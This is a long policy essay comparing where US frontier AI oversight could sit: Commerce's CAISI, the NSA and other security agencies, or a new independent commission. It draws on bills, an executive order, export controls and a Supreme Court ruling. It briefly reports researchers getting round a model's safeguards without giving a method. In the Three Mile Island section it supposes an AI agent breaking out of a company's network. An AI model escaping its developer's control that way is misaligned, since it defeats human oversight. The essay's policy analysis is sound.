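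*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that no private market for independent assurance exists yet. The government should therefore do the first assessments itself and hand the work over gradually if good auditors emerge. Even then, a public body would need to be able to tell competent auditors from bad ones.

Commerce also has experience as a regulator. Its Bureau of Industry and Security licenses exports of advanced chips and can seek criminal penalties against companies that evade the rules. Its fisheries service sets catch limits and fines fishermen who exceed them. Congress would be adding an office to a department that already has lawyers, inspectors and procedures for handling trade secrets.

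How much time this saves depends on the bill. SAFE would use CAISI directly, while the July FRONTIER Act would have created a new office without it, giving up most of the advantage. CAISI is also so small that a few resignations can remove most of the expertise Congress hopes to build on. The LessWrong post on the implementing office noted that Chris Fall and Paul Christiano had just left, and expressed doubt that CAISI would be "particularly functional" in the near future.

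### Three objections

Commerce exists to help American business, and it is trying to sell American AI abroad under an export programme that President Trump ordered in July 2025. When Lutnick renamed CAISI, he also gave it the job of guarding American companies against burdensome foreign regulation. A Commerce official who stopped a leading model would be hurting a product that colleagues were promoting. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in the 1970s largely because of a similar conflict.

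Supporters can reply that Commerce has dealt with the same conflict before. In 1987 it moved export controls out of the International Trade Administration, which promotes exports, and into a separate bureau. A separate AI office with its own budget and confirmed head could work similarly. This seems to me the right remedy for everyday pressure from colleagues, though it cannot help much against pressure from superiors.

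The Commerce Department often takes direction from above, because its secretary serves at the president's pleasure. In April 2025 the department told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chips to China. By August the administration had agreed to allow the sales, and President Trump had negotiated a deal in which Nvidia would give the government 15% of the revenue from them. The licensing staff's view of the security risk probably didn't decide the outcome.

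The July FRONTIER Act offers some protection against this. The Secretary must put the reasons for a final stop order in writing and publish them with redactions, and a developer can challenge the order in court. Congress receives a copy within three days. The bill also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would limit informal threats like Michael's in October, although an administration could still cite a different reason, such as espionage.

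Almost all of these safeguards apply only when the Secretary acts. If the Secretary does nothing about an auditor's warning, there is no order to publish or challenge. Under the bill, the Secretary must consult the under secretary but need not follow the advice, and the twice-yearly reports to Congress need not list warnings the Secretary declined to act on. Requiring the Secretary to explain each refusal to Congress in writing would be an easy improvement. Supporters of a Commerce office also reply that independence is hard to find elsewhere, since President Trump has dismissed members of independent commissions too.

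The last objection is that CAISI is used to relying on companies' cooperation. Its testers see unreleased models because companies invite them, and a company that expects a fine may stop doing so. Staff who have spent years keeping those relationships friendly may also be slow to recommend penalties, even after the law changes. H.R. 9363 protects CAISI's access by forbidding governments from using what the companies share, but it gives up enforcement to do so.

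Compulsory access removes most of this problem, because a company cannot withdraw access that the law requires. But voluntary testing is valuable partly because it encourages candour, and a law can more easily make a company hand over a model than make its engineers volunteer their doubts about it. Aviation partly solves this by letting pilots report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, which passes the lessons to the Federal Aviation Administration without the names. Congress could have CAISI receive near-miss reports on similar terms and leave penalties to the Office of AI Security. This would be harder to arrange under SAFE, which puts testing and enforcement in one body.

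### The committees' share in the choice

Choosing an agency is partly choosing a congressional committee, because each committee writes the laws for particular agencies and oversees them. House Science has jurisdiction over NIST, so a bill about CAISI naturally starts there. House Energy and Commerce handles interstate commerce and consumer protection. In the Senate, the Commerce, Science, and Transportation Committee covers both NIST and most of the rest of the department. A regulator in the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies would fall under the Armed Services and Intelligence committees instead.

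The two House bills reflect this division. H.R. 9363 sends the center's annual report to House Science and Senate Commerce. The FRONTIER Act went jointly to Energy and Commerce and to Science, and four of its six sponsors sit on Energy and Commerce, according to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026). The bill sends notices of stop orders to Energy and Commerce, Senate Commerce and both Judiciary committees, but not to House Science. These committee ties can matter even if no legislator admits to protecting territory, because legislators tend to trust agencies they know, and the members who have worked hardest on frontier AI sit mostly on committees that oversee Commerce.

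Divided jurisdiction also slows AI legislation. In September, Trahan and Don Beyer, a Democrat on the House Science Committee, led ten members of both parties in asking House leaders to move AI bills urgently through the relevant committees (Office of Representative Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). They wrote that the committees had already approved dozens of bipartisan bills.

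Some senators want a new committee on AI. In September, Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan select committee to coordinate AI policy (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). John Hickenlooper of Colorado took up the idea on 19 November in a letter to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, the rivals to lead the Senate's new Democratic majority. He proposed a select committee with enough power and resources to keep up with the technology (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). It would "complement" the existing committees, and its members could follow AI full time instead of also covering subjects such as fisheries and airlines.

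Van Hollen answered with a different plan. He would form a bipartisan joint committee and strengthen oversight by the existing committees, while moving bills that require independent evaluation of AI companies (Giella, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*, 2026). Senate Democrats were still debating the quickest route to new rules (Associated Press, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, 2026).

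A select committee may have no power to write laws. When Speaker Nancy Pelosi created one on climate change in 2007, John Dingell, who chaired the Energy and Commerce Committee, objected, and she agreed that it would not draft legislation. It held many hearings, but the climate bill that the House passed in 2009 came out of Energy and Commerce. If a new AI committee did get power over legislation, the existing chairs would have to give some up, and negotiating this could take months of a two-year Congress. Hickenlooper also wrote that his committee would help in "positioning Democrats as the party Americans trust", which is a poor argument for a committee whose bills would need Republican votes to get past a filibuster.

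Most joint committees only study and report. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was the major exception. It could write legislation, and it controlled nuclear policy in both chambers from 1946 until the 1970s. It knew the subject thoroughly, but it also became one of the nuclear industry's most dependable supporters.

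## The case for the national-security agencies

A regulator in the Commerce Department would have to ask other agencies for much of what it needed to know about the most serious dangers. To find out whether a model can help someone design a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know which of its answers are correct, and the correct answers are secret under the Atomic Energy Act. Similarly, when a model finds a flaw in widely used software, how urgently it needs fixing depends partly on whether Russian or Chinese hackers already know about it. The agency most likely to have that information is the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's most sensitive systems.

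The worst plausible disasters, such as a long blackout or an engineered epidemic, could well be attacks by criminals, terrorists or hostile states, and the national-security agencies have spent decades studying such attackers. They can keep a test secret, so that developers can't train a model to pass it and adversaries can't learn what the United States fears. They also see intelligence about foreign attempts to steal models that no civilian regulator could collect itself.

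The security agencies also have the staff. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and personnel to attack-test the best models and handle a sudden failure of encryption. Tens of thousands of people work at its Fort Meade compound, while CAISI has at most $10 million a year. Calling the NSA the only such agency goes too far, because CAISI tested the two most disputed models of the summer. Codebreaking skill is also little help with pathogens, on which the government's expertise is spread across the Energy Department's laboratories, the Army's research institute at Fort Detrick and the health agencies. The argument from expertise therefore supports the NSA for cyber risks and other agencies for biology, and a security regulator covering both would have to borrow staff much as Commerce would.

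### Executive Order 14409

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the NSA a central role. Much of the order concerns defending computer networks. The Treasury, for example, was to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies could coordinate the search for software flaws and the release of patches. Section 3 deals with new models and works in four steps.

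1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests of a model's advanced cyber capabilities, and a threshold on it. A model that reaches the threshold is a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the NSA makes "such a determination", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The phrase could mean choosing the threshold, deciding that a particular model has reached it, or both.
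3. A developer may ask whether a model it is still building is covered. If so, it may give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early, so that they can use it to strengthen critical infrastructure such as power grids and banks.

The 30 days come before the model's release to partners, not its public release, and the order does not limit how long partners may have the model to themselves. A May draft would have allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The White House also added the Commerce Secretary to the list of officials to consult on the overall design. But the order does not name Commerce among the officials involved in the NSA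 director's determination, even though Commerce's CAISI had been testing models for nearly two years.

A larger gap is that the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so the threshold would not cover a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking. The threshold also determines only which models the government examines, not which ones a developer may release.

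Section 3 ends by stating that it does not authorise any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that if the scheme really is voluntary, a major developer could decline to take part, or the review could be too short to find the danger. It adds that a government store of sensitive details about models would attract spies. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* is more hopeful, because the order creates a government benchmark that can measure when a model has become dangerous, which a workable mandatory system would need. Congress could add the legal duty later.

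The agencies had 60 days to finish the voluntary framework. On 3 August an official confirmed that it was final and that the White House would discuss it with companies the next day, but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House had not published it when CBS News checked on 10 September, or when Conner wrote for Lawfare in mid-October.

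The administration has good reason to keep the test questions secret, but not the procedure. Bar examiners keep their questions secret and still publish who may sit the exam, who marks it and how to appeal. The administration could publish the equivalent rules for its own tests without helping hackers.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June, a week after the order. It released Fable 5 to the public with heavy safeguards against misuse, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks. Researchers at Amazon then found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

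On the afternoon of Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement applied both inside the United States and abroad, including to Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

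Lutnick had used an "is-informed" letter, with which Commerce privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security notes that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to firms selling chipmaking equipment and semiconductors to China. Lutnick's letter cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It also cited a regulation that lets Commerce demand a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

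Neither power fits well. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the regulation concerns particular countries, but the letter covered every foreigner. Commerce had also advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it had none.

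People who use Fable receive answers to their questions but never see the model's weights. Commerce could argue that the answers still give something away, because a rival can train its own model on enough of them. But the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department's own rules don't treat showing a foreigner compiled software inside the United States as an export, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

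Anthropic complied with the directive but objected to it in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It called the weakness narrow and said that no developer could yet build safeguards that resist every attempt to bypass them. It argued that if one narrow failure justified a recall, releases of new frontier models would essentially stop. The company still wanted government to be able to block unsafe releases, under a statute with a fair and open process.

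The administration gives a different account. A senior official told Fox Business, in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, that the company had not taken the government's concerns seriously enough. Someone close to Anthropic replied that officials had given no details in their first call and had only asked the company to take Fable down. Nobody outside those calls can determine which account is right, which is one of the drawbacks of regulating by phone and private letter.

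Lutnick lifted the restrictions in two stages. On 26 June he allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, citing "significant progress" in the talks, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. The conditions, according to DW, were that Anthropic look for security risks and deal with them, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for these models and future ones. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. The condition about future models matters most, because it turned an emergency order about two products into a lasting arrangement with Anthropic.

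Anthropic also added a safeguard that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but refuses more harmless programming requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models already on the market could find the same flaws. If so, the marginal risk from this weakness (what it added to the tools attackers already had) was close to nothing. More than 80 cybersecurity executives had signed a letter calling the threat overstated. Still, officials had to act before those comparisons were complete. A brief halt while somebody ran them would have been defensible, but an eighteen-day halt is harder to defend.

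The episode is odd evidence for putting security agencies in charge, because they had only a small formal part in it. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. Ordinary export licences go to the State, Defense and Energy departments for comment, but is-informed letters need no such sign-off. Asked who had assessed the danger, Kessler pointed to CAISI (S&P Global, 2026), so Commerce used a national-security power on the advice of its own testers.

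### OpenAI's Sol and the argument about licensing

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 at the time. On 26 June it announced only a limited preview of the model family, whose flagship is called Sol, and said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it was doing so at the government's request. About 20 partners got access, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer CAISI's questions, according to Quartz (2026). Federal reviewers raised concerns about the model, and OpenAI worked through them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had made "many changes" after this exchange and called the government's technical abilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). Sol was released to the public on 9 July.

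If Altman's account is right, the review worked as a good regulator's would. Competent testers found problems, the developer fixed them, and the delay was under two weeks. Results like this also persuade people to make the arrangement permanent.

In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner explains why he calls the arrangement licensing without a statute. He argues that no single step created a licence, but the government now sets the standard a model must meet, helps decide who gets it first and influences when everyone else does, and companies have seen what happened to Anthropic. He allows that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He worries about what a president could do with the same tools in secret, such as giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or holding back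 a company that competes with one the president's family has invested in. The second example is more plausible than it sounds because, according to Quartz, Altman confirmed that OpenAI and the administration were discussing a government shareholding in the company.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, has made the same complaint as the administration's opponents. Its *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the system as involuntary licensing in practice, and added that even the administration did not seem to know what a developer would have to do to satisfy it. This is arguably worse than ordinary licensing, because an applicant for a pilot's licence, for example, can look up the requirements.

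The administration rejects the description. "No such permission is required or granted," a White House official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and said the companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. The official cited the June order's clause ruling out mandatory licensing and said any testing or meetings were voluntary.

This is legally correct, since OpenAI could have released Sol to everyone on 26 June without breaking any published rule. But Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the order's pathway. A company that believes him will treat the bureau's requests as instructions. Spencer Fane found no criteria in Lutnick's June letter for bringing the controls back, and nothing about a hearing or an appeal, so the company also doesn't know how to avoid them.

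This may happen more often than the two public cases suggest. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He likens this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he approves of it. President Trump has since put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, whose remit includes the NSA, in charge of a Super Intelligence Task Force.

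### Who checks the NSA?

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets the NSA director's "determination" as covering both the standard and its application. One official would then both set the standard and apply it, and no outside expert could catch a mistake. The threshold might be so low that harmless models were delayed for weeks, or so high that a dangerous one was never reviewed, and with a classified benchmark the public would not see either error.

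The federation proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. The federation would also have NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

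This would cost little and would probably catch technical errors. But the proposed centres depend on government funding, and several work closely with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would be freer to contradict OpenAI than to contradict the NSA, so checking the NSA's judgments would have to fall to a congressional committee with cleared staff or to an inspector general.

Independence matters because the NSA has its own uses for a model that is good at hacking. It gathers intelligence partly by exploiting flaws in software, so it benefits when they go unfixed. For years it kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret. Its tool for exploiting that flaw leaked in 2017, and attackers soon used it to spread WannaCry, malicious software that disrupted hospitals across Britain. According to the Congressional Research Service, three days after the June order President Trump signed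 a memorandum directing the security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff. The NSA would therefore be a customer of the companies it reviews, and might want the hacking ability that a cautious regulator would ask them to remove.

### The Energy Department and Homeland Security

Some legislators would use a different security body. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would put a testing programme in the Energy Department. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to submit to testing, including classified testing, before deploying them, but would not have to pass. Those who skipped the testing and deployed anyway would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The department would use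 the results to propose a permanent system to Congress.

The Energy Department is a reasonable choice because it covers more of the relevant dangers than the NSA does. Its national laboratories design nuclear weapons, run some of the world's fastest computers and employ biologists who work on biological threats. It also already holds the nuclear secrets a tester would need. But the department is also an enthusiastic user of AI. Since November 2025 it has led the Genesis Mission, a presidential programme to speed up science with AI, on which it works with the frontier developers. When Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, it separated safety regulation, which went to a new commission, from the development of nuclear energy, which eventually went to the Energy Department.

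The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from July 2026, would give the Department of Homeland Security a narrower power to shut down a dangerous model. Through its cybersecurity agency, CISA, the department knows the operators of power grids, pipelines and water systems, so it would hear early about an attack in progress and could judge what a shutdown would disrupt. But CISA lost about a third of its staff in 2025. Without testers of its own, Homeland Security would rely on the NSA or CAISI to tell it when to act. That arrangement might work in an emergency but would do little about a dangerous model that had not yet harmed anyone.

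The American AI Security Act, from September 2026, is another attempt to give a security body the task. Regardless of which departments they choose, the Hawley-Blumenthal and Kill Switch bills have a clear advantage over the June order because Congress would have voted for the power. A company could therefore read what the law required of it and argue in court that officials had exceeded their authority.

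### The request to pause cryptography research

The best recent evidence for relying on the NSA comes from cryptography, its own field. VandeHei reports that during 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, and to a lesser extent Google, told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. On 3 December The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause this research and to confine any later work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. OpenAI had already told its researchers in mid-November to stop using its systems on such problems, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

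No sector regulator could have judged how serious the mathematical weaknesses were, whether a foreign service might find or steal the same results, and how much to tell the public before banks and hospitals could change their systems. The NSA has people who can do all three. On 2 December it joined CISA and the National Cyber Director in urging organisations to move at once to newer encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers. That public warning is evidence that the NSA cares about more than reading other people's messages.

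Anthropic and OpenAI replied in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). They said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies had promptly told the government and consulted it on what to disclose. They defended the research by arguing that finding a weakness early gives defenders time and that people trust a cipher only after experts have repeatedly failed to break it. They promised to move their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, years ahead of their earlier plans. Ma (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that the companies had also restricted access to the research, and Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that they will not publish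 their methods. The companies did not announce a pause, and VandeHei could not establish whether every company had agreed to one.

The NSA has tried something similar before. In 1981, after years of friction between the agency and university researchers, a study group under the American Council on Education recommended that cryptographers voluntarily send the NSA their papers before publishing. Some did, but the field kept growing in universities and companies, and its work now protects most of the internet. A pause by two American companies faces the same difficulty because, as they point out in their statement, other countries have laboratories too. It could still give everyone a few useful months to change their encryption.

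On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI down (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Outsiders have no document to check this against. Executive Order 14409 provides for access to finished or nearly finished models but does not cover requests to stop a line of research, so an official who made such a request would not have to record it, justify it or tell Congress.

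## The case for a new independent agency

The NSA and the Commerce Department both have other work to do, and both take orders from the president. Some people want Congress to create an agency that regulates only AI and is partly independent of the White House. The idea is about ten years old.

### From algorithms to frontier models

The lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed such an agency in "An FDA for Algorithms", a 2017 law review article. He argued that some learning algorithms would become so hard to predict or explain that a court could not work out who was at fault for an accident. His agency would grade algorithms by how predictable they were, from those that followed fixed instructions to those that could improve themselves. It would write performance standards and require approval before the most dangerous algorithms went on sale.

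Sam Altman took a similar idea to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He said a new agency should license models above a certain level of capability and withdraw the licence of any company that broke its safety standards. That September, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, who led the subcommittee, published a framework that would require developers of general-purpose models like GPT-4 to get a licence from an independent oversight body. The body could audit developers and would have strict conflict-of-interest rules for its own staff.

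None of the three men stuck to this plan. In May 2025, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". The senators' September 2025 bill gave testing to the Energy Department instead of an independent body. A year later, the senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their current AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

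Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, revived the idea in June 2026 by calling for a body like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. In September, Khanna (2026) wrote that the country needed an agency, like those for nuclear power and aeroplanes, to certify that a developer could contain a model. Those two agencies differ in structure, since five commissioners run the NRC, while the Federal Aviation Administration has a single head and is part of the Transportation Department.

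Later that month Khanna gave CNBC a summary of his planned Human Control Over AI Act. Its agency would license both the training and deployment of models and regulate the advanced chips that developers use (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*). Independent auditors would work inside every frontier developer and report directly to the agency. The bill would ban models that improve themselves until federal safeguards existed and the agency had approved the work. The MONITOR Act, by comparison, would require approval only for releases.

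Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who ran the Obama White House office that reviews regulations, proposes a more modest agency in *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026). Its five members could investigate companies, make rules, impose civil penalties and issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. He is unsure whether they should also license models.

### How a commission works

The president nominates the five members of a typical commission, and the Senate confirms them. No more than three may belong to one party. Members serve fixed terms that end in different years. With five-year terms, a new president would not have chosen a majority until the third year, unless a member resigned. But the president can usually pick the chair at once, and the chair directs most of the staff and sets the agenda.

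A commission hires its own lawyers and experts, and asks Congress for its own budget. A 1976 law requires it to hold most meetings of its members in public. Unfortunately, this often leads commissioners to avoid discussing cases together and send their assistants to talk instead.

Suppose Google asked such a commission for permission to release a model. The staff would test it and make a recommendation, Google would respond, and the commissioners would vote. If they refused by three votes to two, the majority would publish its reasons and the minority would publish a dissent, with dangerous details redacted. Google could challenge the decision in court, using the dissent as the starting point for its case. In formal cases, commissioners must also put any private lobbying on the record. Anthropic had none of these safeguards in June 2026, when the government imposed export controls on its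 models by private letter.

### Rival companies and political favour

The strongest argument for independence is that a frontier regulator would make decisions about a handful of companies competing for the same customers. If it delayed Anthropic's best model for a month, OpenAI and Google would gain a month's sales. Officials who answer to one politician could use that power to reward friends. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that, after the export controls, Representative Trahan complained that the administration was choosing "company by company" who got access to the newest model, with "No law. No process. No oversight". Nobody has shown that officials meant to help a competitor, but the government was also discussing a shareholding in OpenAI, and it published no record that could settle whether they did.

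This argument should appeal to both parties, because neither knows who will be president in 2029. It also appeals to some regulated companies. At a House hearing on nuclear power, industry witnesses wanted faster licensing but warned that the NRC must remain independent and bipartisan, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Latta-Backed Bills Would Speed Nuclear Reactor Construction*. All five NRC commissioners have also told Congress that independence is critical, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC commissioners testify before U.S. House subcommittee*, but the industry's support is stronger evidence because commissioners would be expected to defend their own independence. A reactor may run for sixty years, so its owner needs rules that outlast an election. Stability is less valuable to an AI developer, whose model may be obsolete in a year, though the data centres behind it are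 also long-term investments.

An agency independent of the president can still treat rival companies unfairly. The Civil Aeronautics Board was a five-member bipartisan commission that decided which airlines could fly which routes. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications to start new scheduled airlines and granted none. The established airlines had captured it without the White House's help. An AI commission with licensing power could similarly protect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google from new competitors, which is one reason some people distrusted Altman's 2023 proposal.

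### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies and required the Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage the industry and to keep it safe. These two duties soon conflicted. In 1956 the commission's expert committee on reactor safety said in a letter that nobody knew enough to be sure that a breeder reactor planned near Detroit could run there without endangering the public. The commission withheld the letter and granted a construction permit. Congress learned of the letter when Thomas Murray, one of the five commissioners, mentioned it in testimony. The reactor partly melted down in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

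Something similar happened with the commission's safety research. In the mid-1960s it updated a study of how bad a reactor accident could be, found much worse results than its published estimate, and did not release them until 1973. By then, small-scale tests in Idaho had suggested that emergency cooling water might fail to reach an overheating core. At long public hearings that began in 1972, some of the commission's own researchers said they doubted its safety rules. The head of its reactor programme had been moving money from safety research to the breeder reactors he favoured.

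Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in October 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and inspection, and a separate agency took over reactor development. Critics of nuclear power had wanted the split for years, and so did many supporters. The 1973 oil embargo had made energy urgent, and these supporters hoped that a regulator the public trusted would license plants faster.

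The Atomic Energy Commission's problems came from having to both promote and regulate nuclear power. Having five members with fixed terms did not prevent them. This history is good evidence against giving AI regulation to the Commerce or Energy Department, which have similar conflicts. It is weaker evidence for a multi-member commission, although Murray's testimony shows how useful one dissenting member can be.

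The NRC also kept some old habits after the split, because most of its first employees came from the old commission. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential inquiry under John Kemeny found that some of the promotional outlook remained. It also concluded that the five commissioners managed the agency badly and recommended a single administrator. President Carter kept the five commissioners but gave the chair sole charge in an emergency. An AI commission would need a similar rule, since an AI agent that has broken out of a company's network may do damage before five commissioners can convene.

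### *Trump v. Slaughter*

Congress used to protect commissioners by letting the president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld this limit in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, reasoning that the Federal Trade Commission's work was more like a legislature's or a court's than the executive's. In March 2025 President Trump fired the commission's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without accusing them of any of these failings. Slaughter sued.

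On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that protecting Federal Trade Commission members from being fired without cause violated the separation of powers, and it overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must be able to remove the people who exercise it, because otherwise voters could not hold anyone responsible. He added that agencies free of the president often become more subservient to Congress. The accountability argument has some force for AI, because voters can punish a president after a disaster but cannot punish a commissioner.

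The ABA Journal reported that Justice Sotomayor, in dissent, predicted "chaos" and wrote that the ruling would upset agencies that Congress had designed around nonpartisan expertise. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists the work that now counts as executive power, including making binding rules for private parties, deciding cases within the agency and suing in federal court. Any serious AI regulator would do at least some of these things, so a president could almost certainly fire its members at will.

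Khanna's two original models have the same problem. Troutman Energy Report's *Supreme Court Ends For-Cause Removal Protections for Members of Independent Federal Agencies* (2026) applies the ruling to the energy commission. Pallone (2026), the senior Democrat on House Energy and Commerce, told a hearing that the president could now fire nuclear regulators "at any time, for any reason". Trump had dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson, a year before the ruling. The president also has other means of control. AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Independence* describes 2025 orders that put the NRC's rulemaking under White House budget officials.

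The Federal Reserve is the main exception. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld the protection for its governors because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition", which goes back to the first national banks. An AI regulator would have no such tradition. Sunstein considers it unlikely, though not impossible, that Congress could make his commission independent. He suggests that a president might publicly promise not to remove members without cause, but no court could enforce the promise.

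Congress could still give part of the job to an office whose head the president cannot dismiss. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, already works this way. A similar office could test models and publish the results, but it could not order a company to do anything, because the Supreme Court held in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws.

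### What independence can still rest on

Congress can still control how an agency makes decisions. The Congressional Research Service suggests Congress could require a minimum number of members, or more than a simple majority, before a commission may act. If a five-member commission needed four votes to act and no party could hold more than three seats, every decision would need support from at least one member outside the majority party.

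A president could respond by firing the other party's members and leaving their seats empty, which could leave the commission with too few members to vote. If developers needed its approval before release, no new model could be released. If they could release models unless the commission voted to stop them, it could not stop any. Congress would have to decide which of these outcomes it preferred when it set the commission's powers.

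Secure funding also offers only limited protection, because it shields an agency from a hostile Congress but not from a hostile director. Congress let the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draw its money from the Federal Reserve, outside the annual budget, and the Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in 2024. But in February 2025 the bureau's acting director, a Trump appointee, declined to request the next payment and told employees to stop most of their work.

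Expert boards have a better record when Congress writes their duties into law. After the Detroit letter came out, Congress required the reactor safety committee to review every licence application and publish its reports. In 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to cut the committee's work to the legal minimum, but the reviews continued because Congress had required them. An AI statute could likewise require a board of outside scientists to publish an opinion on each major decision. The regulator could still ignore the opinion, but the public would be able to see that it had.

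Courts can then compare the published reasons with the evidence. In 2019 the Supreme Court blocked the Commerce Department from adding a citizenship question to the census because the department's stated reason was contrived. This review worked even though the president could fire the Commerce Secretary at will. Courts are much less willing to intervene when an agency does nothing, so Congress would also need to set deadlines for decisions.

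Congress could give nearly all of these protections to an office in the Commerce Department, which weakens the case for a new agency in one respect. A separate commission would still have a single mission, and its minority-party members could object from within for as long as the president left them in office.

### Delay, cost and staff

A new agency takes time to build. President Obama signed the law creating the consumer bureau in July 2010, the bureau opened a year later, and it had no Senate-confirmed director until July 2013. Several generations of AI models would come out during a three-year wait. The NRC opened three months after its law passed because it inherited a working staff. An AI commission could start the same way if Congress transferred CAISI to it. However, CAISI is far smaller than the NRC was in 1975, and the sector regulators would still want CAISI's help.

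Some proposals, including Khanna's ban on self-improving models, would put the burden of delay on developers. A proposed Artificial Superintelligence Ban Act would pause all advanced development until a new cabinet-level agency was running and had issued rules. This would give companies a strong reason to want a functioning regulator, but it would also let a president or a Senate majority extend the pause indefinitely by leaving the agency's posts unfilled.

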